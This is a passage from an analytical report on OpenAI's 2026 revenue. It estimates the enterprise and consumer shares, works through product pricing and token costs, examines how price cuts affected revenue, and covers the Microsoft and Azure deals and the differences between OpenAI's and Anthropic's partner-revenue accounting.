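The totals are calculated backwards from $50 billion in September. The shares are based on the assumption that enterprise reached exactly half of revenue in July, so they would be higher if it got there earlier and lower if it got there later. Enterprise would have had a majority by the end of September as long as its June share was above 42.8%.

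If each figure is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, then July at $34 billion, August at $40 billion and September at $50 billion give monthly sales of $2.8 billion, $3.3 billion and $4.2 billion, or $10.3 billion in sales for the quarter. If the figures describe the pace on the last day of each month, the average within each month was lower and the quarter comes to about $9.4 billion. The reported $10 billion lies between these two estimates.

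Even with the lower figures for July and August, an annual pace of $70 billion in September would give $12 billion for the quarter by the first method, a fifth more than OpenAI booked. The $70 billion figure therefore cannot be the annual pace of the revenue in OpenAI's accounts, though it could still describe what customers paid through all channels.

August's figure of more than $40 billion looks slightly too high as well. The growth rates imply $34 billion at the end of July and $38 billion on 19 August. Dina reports that a person with knowledge of the August figure later told The Information that it included revenue from Microsoft's sales to its cloud customers. OpenAI had stopped receiving that revenue months earlier. The same problem may explain why reports in May put annualised revenue at just over $30 billion, above the $28 billion implied for the end of June.

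This could also reverse the enterprise majority that Friar announced, because the lead is so small. If enterprise supplied 51% of a $40 billion total, and $2 billion of that was old Microsoft revenue, enterprise would have $18.4 billion of the remaining $38 billion, or 48%. There is no evidence that Friar's comparison included the Microsoft money.

### How much consumer revenue grew

Consumer revenue was still growing when enterprise revenue passed it. In September, Mills reported that OpenAI's consumer business added more revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. Total consumer revenue for the quarter was almost certainly still below the total for 2025, when consumers supplied between 60% and 70% of OpenAI's $13.07 billion in revenue, or roughly $8 billion to $9 billion. OpenAI's total revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, and about half of it came from companies.

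The claim is plausible if "added" means the increase in annualised revenue. Annualised consumer revenue rose from a little over $4 billion at the end of 2024 to between $12 billion and $13 billion a year later, an increase of about $8 billion. Based on a June enterprise share of 45.5%, it rose from about $15.4 billion to $23.4 billion during the third quarter of 2026, also about $8 billion. The two increases are too close to confirm that the quarter's was larger. Over the same three months, annualised enterprise revenue grew by about $14 billion, from $12.8 billion to $26.6 billion.

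## July to September 2026: what companies bought and why they spent more

The number of businesses using OpenAI's products had taken a year to double, but 杨 reports that Friar said the enterprise business doubled in the third quarter alone. If customer numbers kept growing at their earlier pace, they rose by about 19% that quarter, so average spending per customer rose by nearly 70%.

Executives credited several products. In late July, Friar and Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, named the GPT-5.6 models, the workplace agent ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex, according to Quartz (2026). In November, Friar named coding and cybersecurity products and assistants called Dots, which companies were starting to adopt. The agents run on the models, so a company that uses Codex more also buys more of GPT-5.6, and nobody outside OpenAI can divide the revenue between the agents and the models.

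### The products and how they earn money

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July in three versions: Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). API customers pay separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it generates. Recently processed text counts as cached input and costs a tenth of the normal input price. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists promotional prices for Sol of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, starting on 21 August.

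OpenAI released ChatGPT Work at the same time as GPT-5.6, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. ChatGPT Work does for office staff roughly what Codex does for programmers. For example, an employee can ask it to collect figures from several sources and draft a presentation. Both agents draw on the same allowance and have the same token prices.

Smaller firms can buy ChatGPT Business, which is for teams of 2 to 200 people. A Standard seat costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing. By late September there was also a Premium seat at $125, or $100 with annual billing, which allows five times as much use, according to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*. If two people in a ten-person firm move from Standard to Premium, the firm's monthly bill rises from $250 to $450, even though it has added no users.

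Business seats include a limited amount of agent use, and staff who use it up need their employer to buy credits. Enterprise customers with credit contracts have looser limits by default, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. Their employees share one pool of credits with no individual caps. They can continue after the pool runs out, and OpenAI may bill the company for the extra use. A large customer's spending can therefore grow without anyone approving a new purchase.

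Other Enterprise contracts charge in dollars per token. A million Sol input tokens cost 100 credits on OpenAI's credit price list and $4 on its dollar price list, so a credit is worth about 4 cents before any discount. A typical Codex task on GPT-6.2 Sol, a model from November, costs 2 to 15 credits, or 8 to 60 cents. A typical PowerPoint task costs 10 to 50 credits, or 40 cents to $2.

| Product | What companies pay | On sale in the third quarter |
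|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output | From July, at $5 and $30 until 21 August |
| Codex | Allowance in a seat, then credits or tokens | All quarter |
| ChatGPT Work | The same as Codex | From July |
| Daybreak Blue, for security work | The same as GPT-5.6 Sol | By August |
| Daybreak Red, for approved security customers | $12.50 and $75, or $20 and $100 with GPT-6 Cyber | By August; no date for GPT-6 Cyber |
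| GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | From 22 September |
| Dots | Premium seat, or a test version for Enterprise | From 29 September |

Companies use Daybreak, OpenAI's line of cybersecurity products, to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The Red models cost three to five times as much per token as Sol, so they could bring in substantial revenue from few customers. Friar did not give a revenue figure for them.

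Some products launched too late to have caused the quarter's growth. A day before the quarter ended, OpenAI launched Dots, which are agents that each have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. The *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) promised that using them would not count toward customers' allowances for the next month. Dots therefore earned next to nothing by 30 September, except perhaps from people who upgraded their plans to get one. The cloud version of Codex Security, which scans a company's code on a schedule, launched the same day.

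GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna became available in Codex and ChatGPT Work eight days before the end of the quarter, too late to explain much of the $10 billion in recognised revenue. They could have had more effect on September's annualised figure, because OpenAI reportedly projects part of it from customers' recent use.

Friar also said sales to small and medium-sized firms grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined. If these sales were close to zero at the start of 2025, they more than doubled in three months. But without a starting figure, their contribution to the total is unknown.

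### One employee's seat and one agent's tokens

A worked example shows why agents raise the amount a company spends on each employee. Suppose a programmer gives an agent six tasks a day for 20 working days, or 120 tasks a month. For each task, the agent reads 100,000 tokens of new material and writes 10,000. It works in many small steps and rereads its earlier material at each one, which adds a million tokens of cached input. At Sol's prices since 21 August, the month costs:

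- New input: 12 million tokens at $4 per million, or $48.
- Cached input: 120 million tokens at $0.40 per million, or $48.
- Output: 1.2 million tokens at $20 per million, or $24.

The total is $120, nearly five times the $25 price of a Standard seat. These token counts are assumptions, but the total is realistic, since OpenAI says Codex costs an average of about $100 to $200 per developer per month.

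A colleague who only chats, asking 20 questions a day with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output each, would use $7.20 worth of tokens a month at the same prices. OpenAI would collect $25 from each employee if both had only fixed-price seats, but if it charged by use, it would collect 17 times as much for the programmer's agent as for the colleague's questions.

The two kinds of charge overlap because a Business seat includes some agent use, so a firm on that plan would pay less than $145 for the seat and the 120 tasks together. But a person's typing speed doesn't limit agent use. Codex tasks in the cloud keep running while the employee's laptop is asleep, and one person can run several at once.

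The choice of model makes an even bigger difference to the bill than the number of tasks.

| Model used for the same 120 tasks | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the top GPT-6 model | $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol before 21 August | $156 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol since 21 August | $120 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra since 30 July | $62 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna since 30 July | $6 |

The table uses the same number of tokens for every model. A weaker model may need several attempts, or fail altogether, so the real gap between Luna and the others is probably smaller.

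### OpenAI's study of enterprise use

On 12 August, OpenAI published *Enterprise signals*, its own figures on how companies use its products. Its researchers analysed use across its enterprise customers worldwide, with identifying details removed, and had software sort a sample of more than 10 million messages by type of work. They did not say how many firms were included.

The researchers ranked customers each month by output tokens per active user and compared the top 10% with "typical" firms, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The top firms generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

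OpenAI redid the ranking each month, so the top firms in June may not be the same ones as in January. Still, the gap suggests that demand was becoming concentrated. The top tenth's share of output tokens would have risen from 22% to 48% in five months under two crude assumptions: that all firms had equal numbers of users, and that the lower 90% used as much on average as the typical firm.

In June, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers generated in Codex and ChatGPT combined. The share was 16.5% among people on personal plans, according to Virtualization Review (2026), which reported on another OpenAI study that month. Agents were a much larger part of use among companies than among consumers. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) attributes part of the high enterprise share to agents writing more on each task, so employees did not necessarily use Codex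 for two-thirds of their requests.

Codex was also spreading beyond programmers. Between February and June, its weekly users at enterprise customers multiplied by 108 in legal departments, by 41 in sales and recruiting, and by 26 in marketing. Engineering grew only fivefold, but from a much higher base, so it could still have added more users than the other departments.

The new users often did technical work. Nearly 75% of messages to agents were for coding or for running systems or other agents, and almost 60% of those from design teams were for coding. Codex seems to have let designers and salespeople do small programming jobs themselves, which may have mattered more at first than automating legal or sales work.

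Token counts are a poor guide to revenue. The study counts only output tokens, but input tokens account for $96 of the $120 bill in the worked example. A million output tokens cost $20 on Sol and $1.20 on Luna, and tokens used within a seat's allowance bring in no extra revenue. Codex use grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to Virtualization Review, yet OpenAI's revenue rose by only 18% in the second quarter.

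The study's usage figures also stop in June, before revenue accelerated. They show that companies were already handing more work to agents, which helps explain a later rise in spending but not why it came in July. OpenAI itself calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value, although it sells them and had an interest in presenting the heaviest users as the firms to imitate.

### From token counts to "cost per unit of intelligence"

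Some companies had treated high token use as a sign of progress, a habit called tokenmaxxing. Altman said in June that the heaviest user inside OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens a month and that someone outside the company used even more, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Tom's Hardware described a developer whose team spent $1.3 million on OpenAI's API in one month. Altman said that customers never mentioned costs at the start of the year, but that costs were now "a huge issue".

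Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reported that by July companies were sending more work to cheaper models and asking for clearer returns. Friar responded with a measure called "useful intelligence per dollar". According to Fortune (2026), a company should ask whether the AI completes work that matters and what each successful task costs, instead of looking at the price of a token.

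In August, Friar told shareholders that customers had gone "from tokenmaxxing to focusing on cost per unit of intelligence", The Next Web reported. Intelligence has no standard unit, but customers can compare the cost of each finished task. If a model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each finished task costs $2 on average. A model that costs $1.50 per attempt and nearly always succeeds is cheaper per finished task.

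This way of counting suits OpenAI because it favours capable models over ones with low token prices. It also gives customers a reason to spend less. Altman said Sol was 54% more token-efficient on agentic coding. If that means each token does 54% more work, a job that used to take 100 tokens takes about 65 and costs about 35% less at the same token price. OpenAI then earns more only if customers give the model more than 1.54 times as much work.

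Customers could also limit spending directly. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains how administrators can set a monthly limit for each user and cap the bill for use beyond the shared pool. Friar said in September that OpenAI was experimenting with charging for business results instead of use.

### When a price cut raises revenue

OpenAI cut prices twice during the quarter. On 30 July it cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, according to its announcement, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). On 21 August it cut Sol's price by 20% for input and 33% for output, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheap Chinese models that anyone can download and run had put pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that customers seemed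 much more interested in price than before.

Revenue from a model is its price per token multiplied by the number of tokens customers pay for. If the price falls by a fraction *c*, paid use must grow to 1/(1 − *c*) times its old level to keep revenue the same.

| Model | Price cut | Use needed to keep revenue level |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 80% | 5 times the old level |
| Terra | 20% | 1.25 times |
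| Sol | 23%, on the mix of tokens in the worked example | 1.3 times |

Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that the price cut had helped raise Luna's use roughly tenfold, according to *OpenAI Offers AI For Chip Design, Touts Cost Advantage Over Open-Source*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. At a fifth of the old price, a tenfold increase in use would double revenue from Luna, while a threefold increase would reduce it by 40%.

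The doubling holds only if customers paid for all the extra tokens. OpenAI also made Luna use up less of the allowances in ChatGPT plans without changing the plans' prices, so some of the tenfold growth may have come from subscribers who paid nothing more.

Even if revenue from Luna doubled, OpenAI's total revenue could have fallen, because customers may have moved work to Luna from more expensive models. Before the price cuts, Sol cost five times as much as Luna. Suppose a company was spending $10 a month on Luna and now uses it ten times as much, for $20. The work it used to do on Luna for $10 would have cost $50 on Sol. If even one-ninth of the added work had previously run on Sol, OpenAI gains $10 a month from Luna and loses $50 from Sol.

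But if the company was about to move that work to a Chinese model, OpenAI would have lost the $50 anyway. Friar argued that Luna cost less than running one of those models, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, through a cloud provider. The tenfold figure shows that the cut made Luna popular, but whether it raised OpenAI's revenue depends on what the customers were using before.

### New models, lower prices, sales staff or rivals' limits

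Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, attributed the recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Enterprise revenue rose 32% in July, but the first price cut came on 30 July, so lower prices explain almost none of that month's growth. By 19 August, enterprise revenue had risen 50% since June, while Sol was still at its original price.

Between the end of July and 19 August, enterprise revenue grew by about 14%, or a little over 20% a month. Growth was slower in the three weeks after the Luna and Terra cuts than in the month before them. The cuts may have reduced revenue at first, or the initial rush to try GPT-5.6 may have been fading. After 19 August, the cut to Sol and the arrival of GPT-6 overlapped, so the growth in those last six weeks can't be attributed to either.

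July's figures are consistent with 吕's explanation that better products, namely Sol and ChatGPT Work, raised spending. Because the two came out together, it is unclear from the sales figures which mattered more. Better models and cheaper models are also not entirely separate explanations, since Sol's efficiency lowered the cost of a finished task weeks before OpenAI changed any prices.

The sales team had been growing since the start of the year. In April OpenAI reported new demand from Goldman Sachs and said DoorDash, an existing customer, was buying more. Large companies often take months to sign a contract and start using a product, so sales work done in the spring could well have produced revenue in the summer. But the larger sales team is less likely to explain the growth among small firms, which can buy ChatGPT Business online without speaking to anyone.

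Rivals' usage limits may also have helped, since a programmer who reaches a limit in Claude Code can switch to Codex the same day. In June Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) pointed to OpenAI's ability to offer it without restrictions. By September Friar cited 25 million users, though not necessarily weekly ones. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their limits during the year, and no published figures show how many customers switched because of them.

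Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, but its quarterly revenue rose by about $5.4 billion, while OpenAI's rose by $3.3 billion. Even allowing for Anthropic's gross reporting, there is little sign that OpenAI grew mainly by taking Anthropic's customers, and many companies were probably paying both.

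## November 2026: whether the share is over half or exactly half

On 4 November 2026, Brockman told a Wall Street Journal technology conference in Napa, California, that most of OpenAI's revenue came from enterprise sales. On 10 November, Friar told the same newspaper that companies and consumers each supplied half. The shares they described may differ by only a percentage point or two, and Friar gave enough other figures to estimate the enterprise share.

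### What Brockman said in Napa

No report of the conference directly quotes Brockman on revenue. 凤凰网科技, a Chinese site that retold the Reuters report, wrote that most revenue came from enterprise sales, while 吕 wrote that companies contributed more than half. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) says "the bulk", which suggests a large majority. Brockman did not disclose a percentage, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026), so a share of 51% would fit what he said.

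The news itself was almost three months old, since Friar had told shareholders in August that enterprise revenue was ahead.

The size of the shift depends on the starting point. 24matins' *OpenAI prépare déjà son avenir à Wall Street* (2026) put the earlier enterprise share at about 30%. That matches the split Friar gave for the start of 2025, but by January 2026 the share was 40%, so roughly half of the rise from 30% to 50% came before 2026.

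Brockman also said that annualised revenue had grown by 70% in the third quarter and that enterprise revenue had doubled. In September, Mills had reported nearly the same two growth rates for annualised revenue since the start of the quarter. Brockman's "most" therefore probably refers to annualised revenue at the end of September or later, not to the revenue OpenAI booked over the whole quarter.

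Asked whether OpenAI could be ready for a stock market listing in 2027, Brockman said "I think so", without committing the company to a date. Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. But OpenAI had already filed confidentially with the SEC, the American markets regulator, by the August shareholder meeting, according to The Next Web. The public version of that filing should contain audited revenue and may finally show how the company divides it.

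Kitson reports that OpenAI was also trying to complete a funding round of about $30 billion before Anthropic's listing. That may explain why Brockman spoke of a majority when the lead was small.

### Friar's figures of 10 November

Friar gave the interview on the day OpenAI presented its third-quarter results to investors. Revenue had risen by nearly 50% from the second quarter, to $10 billion. The enterprise business had doubled over the same period and consumer sales had grown by 20%. Friar also said that ChatGPT had passed 100 million subscribers and had 1.2 billion weekly users.

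In their Chinese accounts of the interview, 杨 and 财联社 both quoted the statement that enterprise had doubled but paraphrased the half-and-half split. Friar may well have said "about half", so there is little reason to read the split as exact.

The Straits Times reported that the quarter's revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, which implies about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If companies supplied 30% of that, they paid about $1 billion and consumers about $2.5 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, each group was paying about $5 billion. Enterprise revenue had grown nearly fivefold in a year while consumer revenue had doubled, so the shift toward companies was large whether their share was 49% or 53%.

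### Calculating the enterprise share

Friar's growth rates can be combined with the two quarterly totals to estimate the share. Let *E* be enterprise revenue and *C* consumer revenue in the second quarter, in billions of dollars. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, so:

- *E* + *C* = 6.7
- 2*E* + 1.2*C* = 10

If both sides had grown by 20%, third-quarter revenue would have been $8.04 billion. It was $10 billion, so the other $1.96 billion must have come from enterprise growing by 100% instead of 20%. That $1.96 billion is 80% of *E*, so *E* is $2.45 billion and *C* is $4.25 billion.

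In the third quarter, enterprise revenue was $4.9 billion and consumer revenue was $5.1 billion. The enterprise share was 49%, up from 37% in the second quarter.

This fits Friar's "half each" closely. Conversely, if each side supplied exactly $5 billion and consumer revenue grew by 20%, enterprise revenue grew by 97%, or roughly doubled. Friar's figures are therefore consistent with one another and with the totals.

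They are consistent only as figures for recognised revenue. Total annualised revenue grew by 77% between the end of June and the end of September. If one business grew by 100% and the other by 20%, the faster-growing one must have supplied 71% of revenue in June to produce that total, and no one has suggested a share near that. Friar's 20% for consumers must therefore compare the whole third quarter with the whole second quarter.

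The number of subscribers is too rough a check to show whether consumer revenue was $5.1 billion or $4.6 billion. Revenue of $5.1 billion is $1.7 billion a month, or about $17 for each of 100 million subscribers, while $4.6 billion would be about $15 each. Both averages are equally plausible, since Go costs $8, Plus costs $20, and some people pay more for Pro.

The result is sensitive to small changes in consumer growth, because consumer revenue was the larger part of the second-quarter total. Keeping the totals the same and assuming that enterprise exactly doubled gives these results:

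| Consumer growth | Enterprise share, second quarter | Enterprise revenue, third quarter | Enterprise share, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40% | $5.4 billion | 54% |
| 19% | 37% | $5.0 billion | 50% |
| 20% | 37% | $4.9 billion | 49% |
| 25% | 32% | $4.3 billion | 43% |

A difference of one percentage point in consumer growth is enough to change whether enterprise had a majority. If Friar rounded consumer growth of 18.5% up to 20%, Brockman's statement was true for the whole quarter.

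The share also depends on how the totals are rounded. It is 51% if third-quarter revenue was $10.1 billion and 47% if it was $9.9 billion. The loss and margin figures that Dina reported from leaked documents are compatible with either total.

In this calculation, faster enterprise growth gives a lower enterprise share. If enterprise revenue grew by 90%, its third-quarter share was 53%, but if it grew by 110%, the share was 46%. This is because the total increase is fixed at $3.3 billion, so with faster growth, enterprise revenue must have started from a smaller base.

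### Why 37% is probably too low

A second-quarter enterprise share of 37% conflicts with what OpenAI said in April, when Dresser put the share at more than 40%. If companies supplied 41% of the first quarter's $5.7 billion, they paid about $2.3 billion. Enterprise revenue would then have grown only 5%, to $2.45 billion, in the second quarter, while consumer revenue would have grown 26%.

A weak spring for enterprise sales is believable, given Brockman's remark about a difficult first half. In July, Bret Taylor told staff that OpenAI was playing catch-up with Anthropic. But Friar said at the same meeting that "Q2 was no slouch", according to Quartz.

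The consumer side is harder to believe because the expected move to the cheaper Go plan would have held back revenue. Growth of 26% in a slow quarter would also have exceeded the 20% Friar reported for a much better quarter.

The August announcement is even harder to reconcile with a share of 37%. Enterprise revenue needed to be about 45% of the total in June to have passed consumer revenue by mid-August. June's revenue was about $2.3 billion, so companies would have paid about $1.05 billion that month. If their share for the whole quarter was 37%, they would have paid $1.4 billion of the $4.4 billion OpenAI took in during April and May, or 32%.

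The enterprise share would therefore have fallen from 41% in March to 32% in April and May, then jumped to 45% in June. No source describes such a drop and recovery. The difference between one month and a quarter cannot explain the gap by itself, so at least one figure must be rounded or measured differently.

### How the statements could fit together

Rounding is the simplest explanation. An executive could easily describe growth of 90% or 95% as doubling, and a 51–49 split as half and half. The table below keeps consumer growth at 20% and the two quarterly totals at $6.7 billion and $10 billion. The August and September columns are rough estimates based on the growth in annualised revenue that OpenAI disclosed during the quarter.

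| Enterprise share, whole third quarter | Enterprise growth from second quarter | Share in second quarter | Share in mid-August | Share at end of September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 100% | 37% | 48% | 51% |
| 51% | 95% | 39% | 50% | 53% |
| 53% | 90% | 42% | 52% | 55% |

If the quarter's share was 49%, Friar and Brockman were both right in November, because companies supplied slightly less than half of the revenue booked for the quarter but slightly more than half of annualized revenue at its end. Friar's August announcement, though, would have been premature by about two percentage points.

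An enterprise share of 51% would make the August announcement narrowly true. A second-quarter share of 53% would also be consistent with Dresser's "more than 40%", but it would mean Friar had rounded generously, because enterprise revenue would have grown by 90% and exceeded consumer revenue by $600 million for the quarter.

Some of the remaining difference could come from comparing annualised with recognised revenue. If companies' use grows by 15% a month, use in the last week is about 5% above the month's average. A 5% increase in all enterprise revenue would raise its share from 49% to 50%. This could have changed the result of a close comparison in August, but it is too small to explain the gap between 37% and 45%.

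OpenAI may also have defined enterprise and consumer revenue differently in August and November. Friar's even split in November had only two categories, so advertising was presumably part of the consumer half. If the August comparison was with subscriptions alone, enterprise revenue could have exceeded subscription revenue with slightly less than 49% of the total. That would bring the first row of the table within a percentage point of the August announcement. A change in how OpenAI counted cloud partners' sales could also have moved the share.

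Rounding explains most of the discrepancy, though no single explanation covers all of it. This explanation doesn't assume that OpenAI changed its accounting or that corporate sales suddenly collapsed. The second-quarter share was probably about 40%, a little higher than Friar's figures imply when taken literally.

Friar's November statement has better support than Brockman's. It refers to a specific quarter, and the growth rates Friar gave produce a share within one percentage point of the one stated. Brockman gave no percentage or period, but his statement was probably true of the pace of sales when he made it. Even the lowest estimate in the table puts the enterprise share just above half at the end of September, and OpenAI had told investors that most of its growth for the rest of the year would come from companies.

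For the third quarter as a whole, the April and August statements make an enterprise share of 51% or 52% somewhat more likely than 49%. If the share was 51%, enterprise revenue was $5.1 billion and consumer revenue was $4.9 billion. Reclassifying $100 million of sales from enterprise to consumer, or 1% of the quarter's revenue, would have made them equal.

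## How sales through Microsoft and other clouds change the picture

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and since an agreement in April 2026 it has kept everything those customers pay. The roughly even split of OpenAI's revenue between companies and consumers in the third quarter therefore leaves out what companies spend on its models through Azure.

### The agreement with Microsoft

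Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its exclusive rights began that year, according to the news site Index.vn. OpenAI could still sell ChatGPT and its API directly, but a company that wanted its leading models from a cloud provider had to use Azure.

OpenAI gave Microsoft 20% of its revenue and received 20% of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which summarises reporting by The Information. If a bank spent $100 on OpenAI's API, OpenAI kept $80, compared with the $20 it received if the bank spent that $100 on its models through Microsoft.

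In 2025 OpenAI gained more freedom over where it bought computing power. That summer it agreed to run services on Google's cloud (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). The investor site Multibagg lists other, undated terms that seem to come from the same year. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's revenue would also change once independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that matches people at most mental work. None of these changes allowed Amazon or Google to sell OpenAI's models.

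The dispute over sales came in February 2026, when OpenAI made Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the only outside cloud provider that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. OpenAI also planned to buy large amounts of computing on Amazon's own chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft considered suing both companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by Quartz (2026), but Directions on Microsoft says it took no legal action.

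OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on 27 April:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its sales.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap, however far its technology advances.

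The statement gives no figure for the cap. Once OpenAI reaches the cap, it will keep more of each sale, but its reported revenue will not change because it already counts sales before subtracting Microsoft's share.

OpenAI probably gave up little revenue in this exchange. Leaked accounts show that Microsoft paid it $303 million in 2025. If all of that was the 20% of Azure sales that Microsoft passes on to OpenAI, Azure customers bought about $1.5 billion of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's cloud partners pass on about 84 cents of each dollar of sales. On those terms, OpenAI could replace the $303 million with about $360 million of sales through other clouds.

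The new terms also give Microsoft good reason to compete with OpenAI's sales team for corporate customers. Microsoft now keeps all the revenue when it sells the models itself, but gets only a fifth when OpenAI sells directly.

### Friar's view of the Azure contract

In the November interview, Friar said the Azure contract had restricted OpenAI. According to 杨's Chinese account, Friar said Anthropic's success with companies had shown how powerful sales through several clouds could be, and she expected such sales to drive strong growth at OpenAI in 2027.

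Anthropic's results give this view some support. According to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, the company's confidential prospectus, which Reuters obtained, shows that 11% of its revenue came through Amazon and Google in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47%, or about $2.16 billion, in 2025. Anthropic told investors that the clouds' sales networks gave it a reach that a single company would struggle to build.

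But some of those customers would presumably have bought directly from Anthropic if they had no other choice. OpenAI also had a large cloud company, Microsoft, selling its models throughout this period. The main difference was how much each AI company earned per sale. OpenAI got $20 of every $100 customers spent through Azure, while Anthropic kept about $84 of every $100 spent through Amazon or Google. If Microsoft paid for the computing behind its Azure sales, the difference in profit was smaller than the difference in revenue.

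The contract also doesn't explain why many programmers preferred Claude Code to Codex in early 2026, since OpenAI was always free to sell Codex itself. The contract is probably part of the reason OpenAI fell behind, but it is also a convenient explanation for an OpenAI executive to give.

Selling through other clouds has its own risks. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies, which also compete with it, could see its prices and contract terms, and that this might affect how much computing power they gave it and how hard they promoted its models. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it.

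### Sales through Amazon and Salesforce

OpenAI put ChatGPT Enterprise on AWS Marketplace on 9 November 2026, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (袁, 2026). The marketplace is an online store where companies buy other firms' software and pay through their Amazon account. Many large companies have already committed to spending a set amount with Amazon, and marketplace purchases can count toward it, so a manager may find it easier to buy ChatGPT this way than to get a new contract approved.

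On 1 December OpenAI and AWS said they would jointly send engineers to help customers install AI systems. A day later OpenAI announced a larger deal with the business software company Salesforce, which will give all its developers and office staff ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex. The same day OpenAI reversed a decision to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, now called Grok Build and owned by Elon Musk.

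No published figure shows what any of these deals has earned. All four announcements came after the third quarter ended, so they added nothing to that quarter's $10 billion. OpenAI may have made some sales through Amazon earlier, under the February and April agreements, but Friar's emphasis on 2027 suggests that those sales were small.

As 袁 describes the deal, Salesforce is a customer of OpenAI, not a reseller. For every 10,000 employees who use $100 of OpenAI's products a month, OpenAI would earn $12 million a year. Even several times that would be less than 1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion. The deal may be worth more as an example to other large employers.

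Sales through AWS Marketplace could add to OpenAI's revenue, but only to the extent that they bring in new spending. If an insurer moves an existing $1 million ChatGPT contract to its Amazon account, OpenAI gains no customer and may have to pay Amazon a commission.

### How the two companies book partner sales

Anthropic reports sales through its cloud partners gross. In its prospectus, it justified this by saying it was the "principal" in the sale, the accounting term for the party responsible for providing the service. Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service, and some customers who buy through the clouds also have contracts directly with Anthropic.

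Dina cites a November comparison in which TechCrunch says OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. For Microsoft's sales, that share should have been zero since April, so TechCrunch's description must either apply to other partners or reflect the old agreement. The zero share may also explain why Reuters reported in October that OpenAI left out cloud partners' sales altogether.

The table follows $100 that a corporate customer spends in each case.

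| Where the customer buys | Revenue the AI company books | What it keeps after paying its partner |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directly | $100 | $80 until it reaches the Microsoft cap |
| OpenAI's models on Azure, before the April agreement | $20 | $20 |
| OpenAI's models on Azure, since then | $0 | $0 |
| Anthropic directly | $100 | $100 |
| Anthropic's models through Amazon or Google | $100 | About $84 |

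OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated Anthropic's own revenue by billions of dollars, Reuters reported in June. Anthropic replied that it was following established accounting rules.

OpenAI's objection is correct for annualised revenue but exaggerated for sales already booked. Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in 2025, or 7.6% of its revenue. Its annualised revenue later passed $47 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and 7.6% of that is about $3.6 billion.

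OpenAI's own practice is also less strict than its criticism suggests. It pays 20% of its revenue to Microsoft but still counts that money as revenue. This is defensible because the payment is part of a broad partnership and OpenAI owes it even on sales Microsoft had no part in. But investors who want to know how much is left after partners take their cut need to subtract it too.

The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model could reach different conclusions about how to report sales through cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic also had different arrangements. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models under its own licence, so OpenAI would have had a weak case for booking the full price as revenue. Anthropic has a stronger case because it sets the price and delivers the service itself.

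By the same reasoning, OpenAI could probably count the full price of ChatGPT Enterprise sold through AWS Marketplace as revenue if it sets the price and runs the service. It has not published an accounting rule for these sales. If it counts them in full, more of its corporate revenue will be comparable with Anthropic's.

### What full counting would do to the enterprise share

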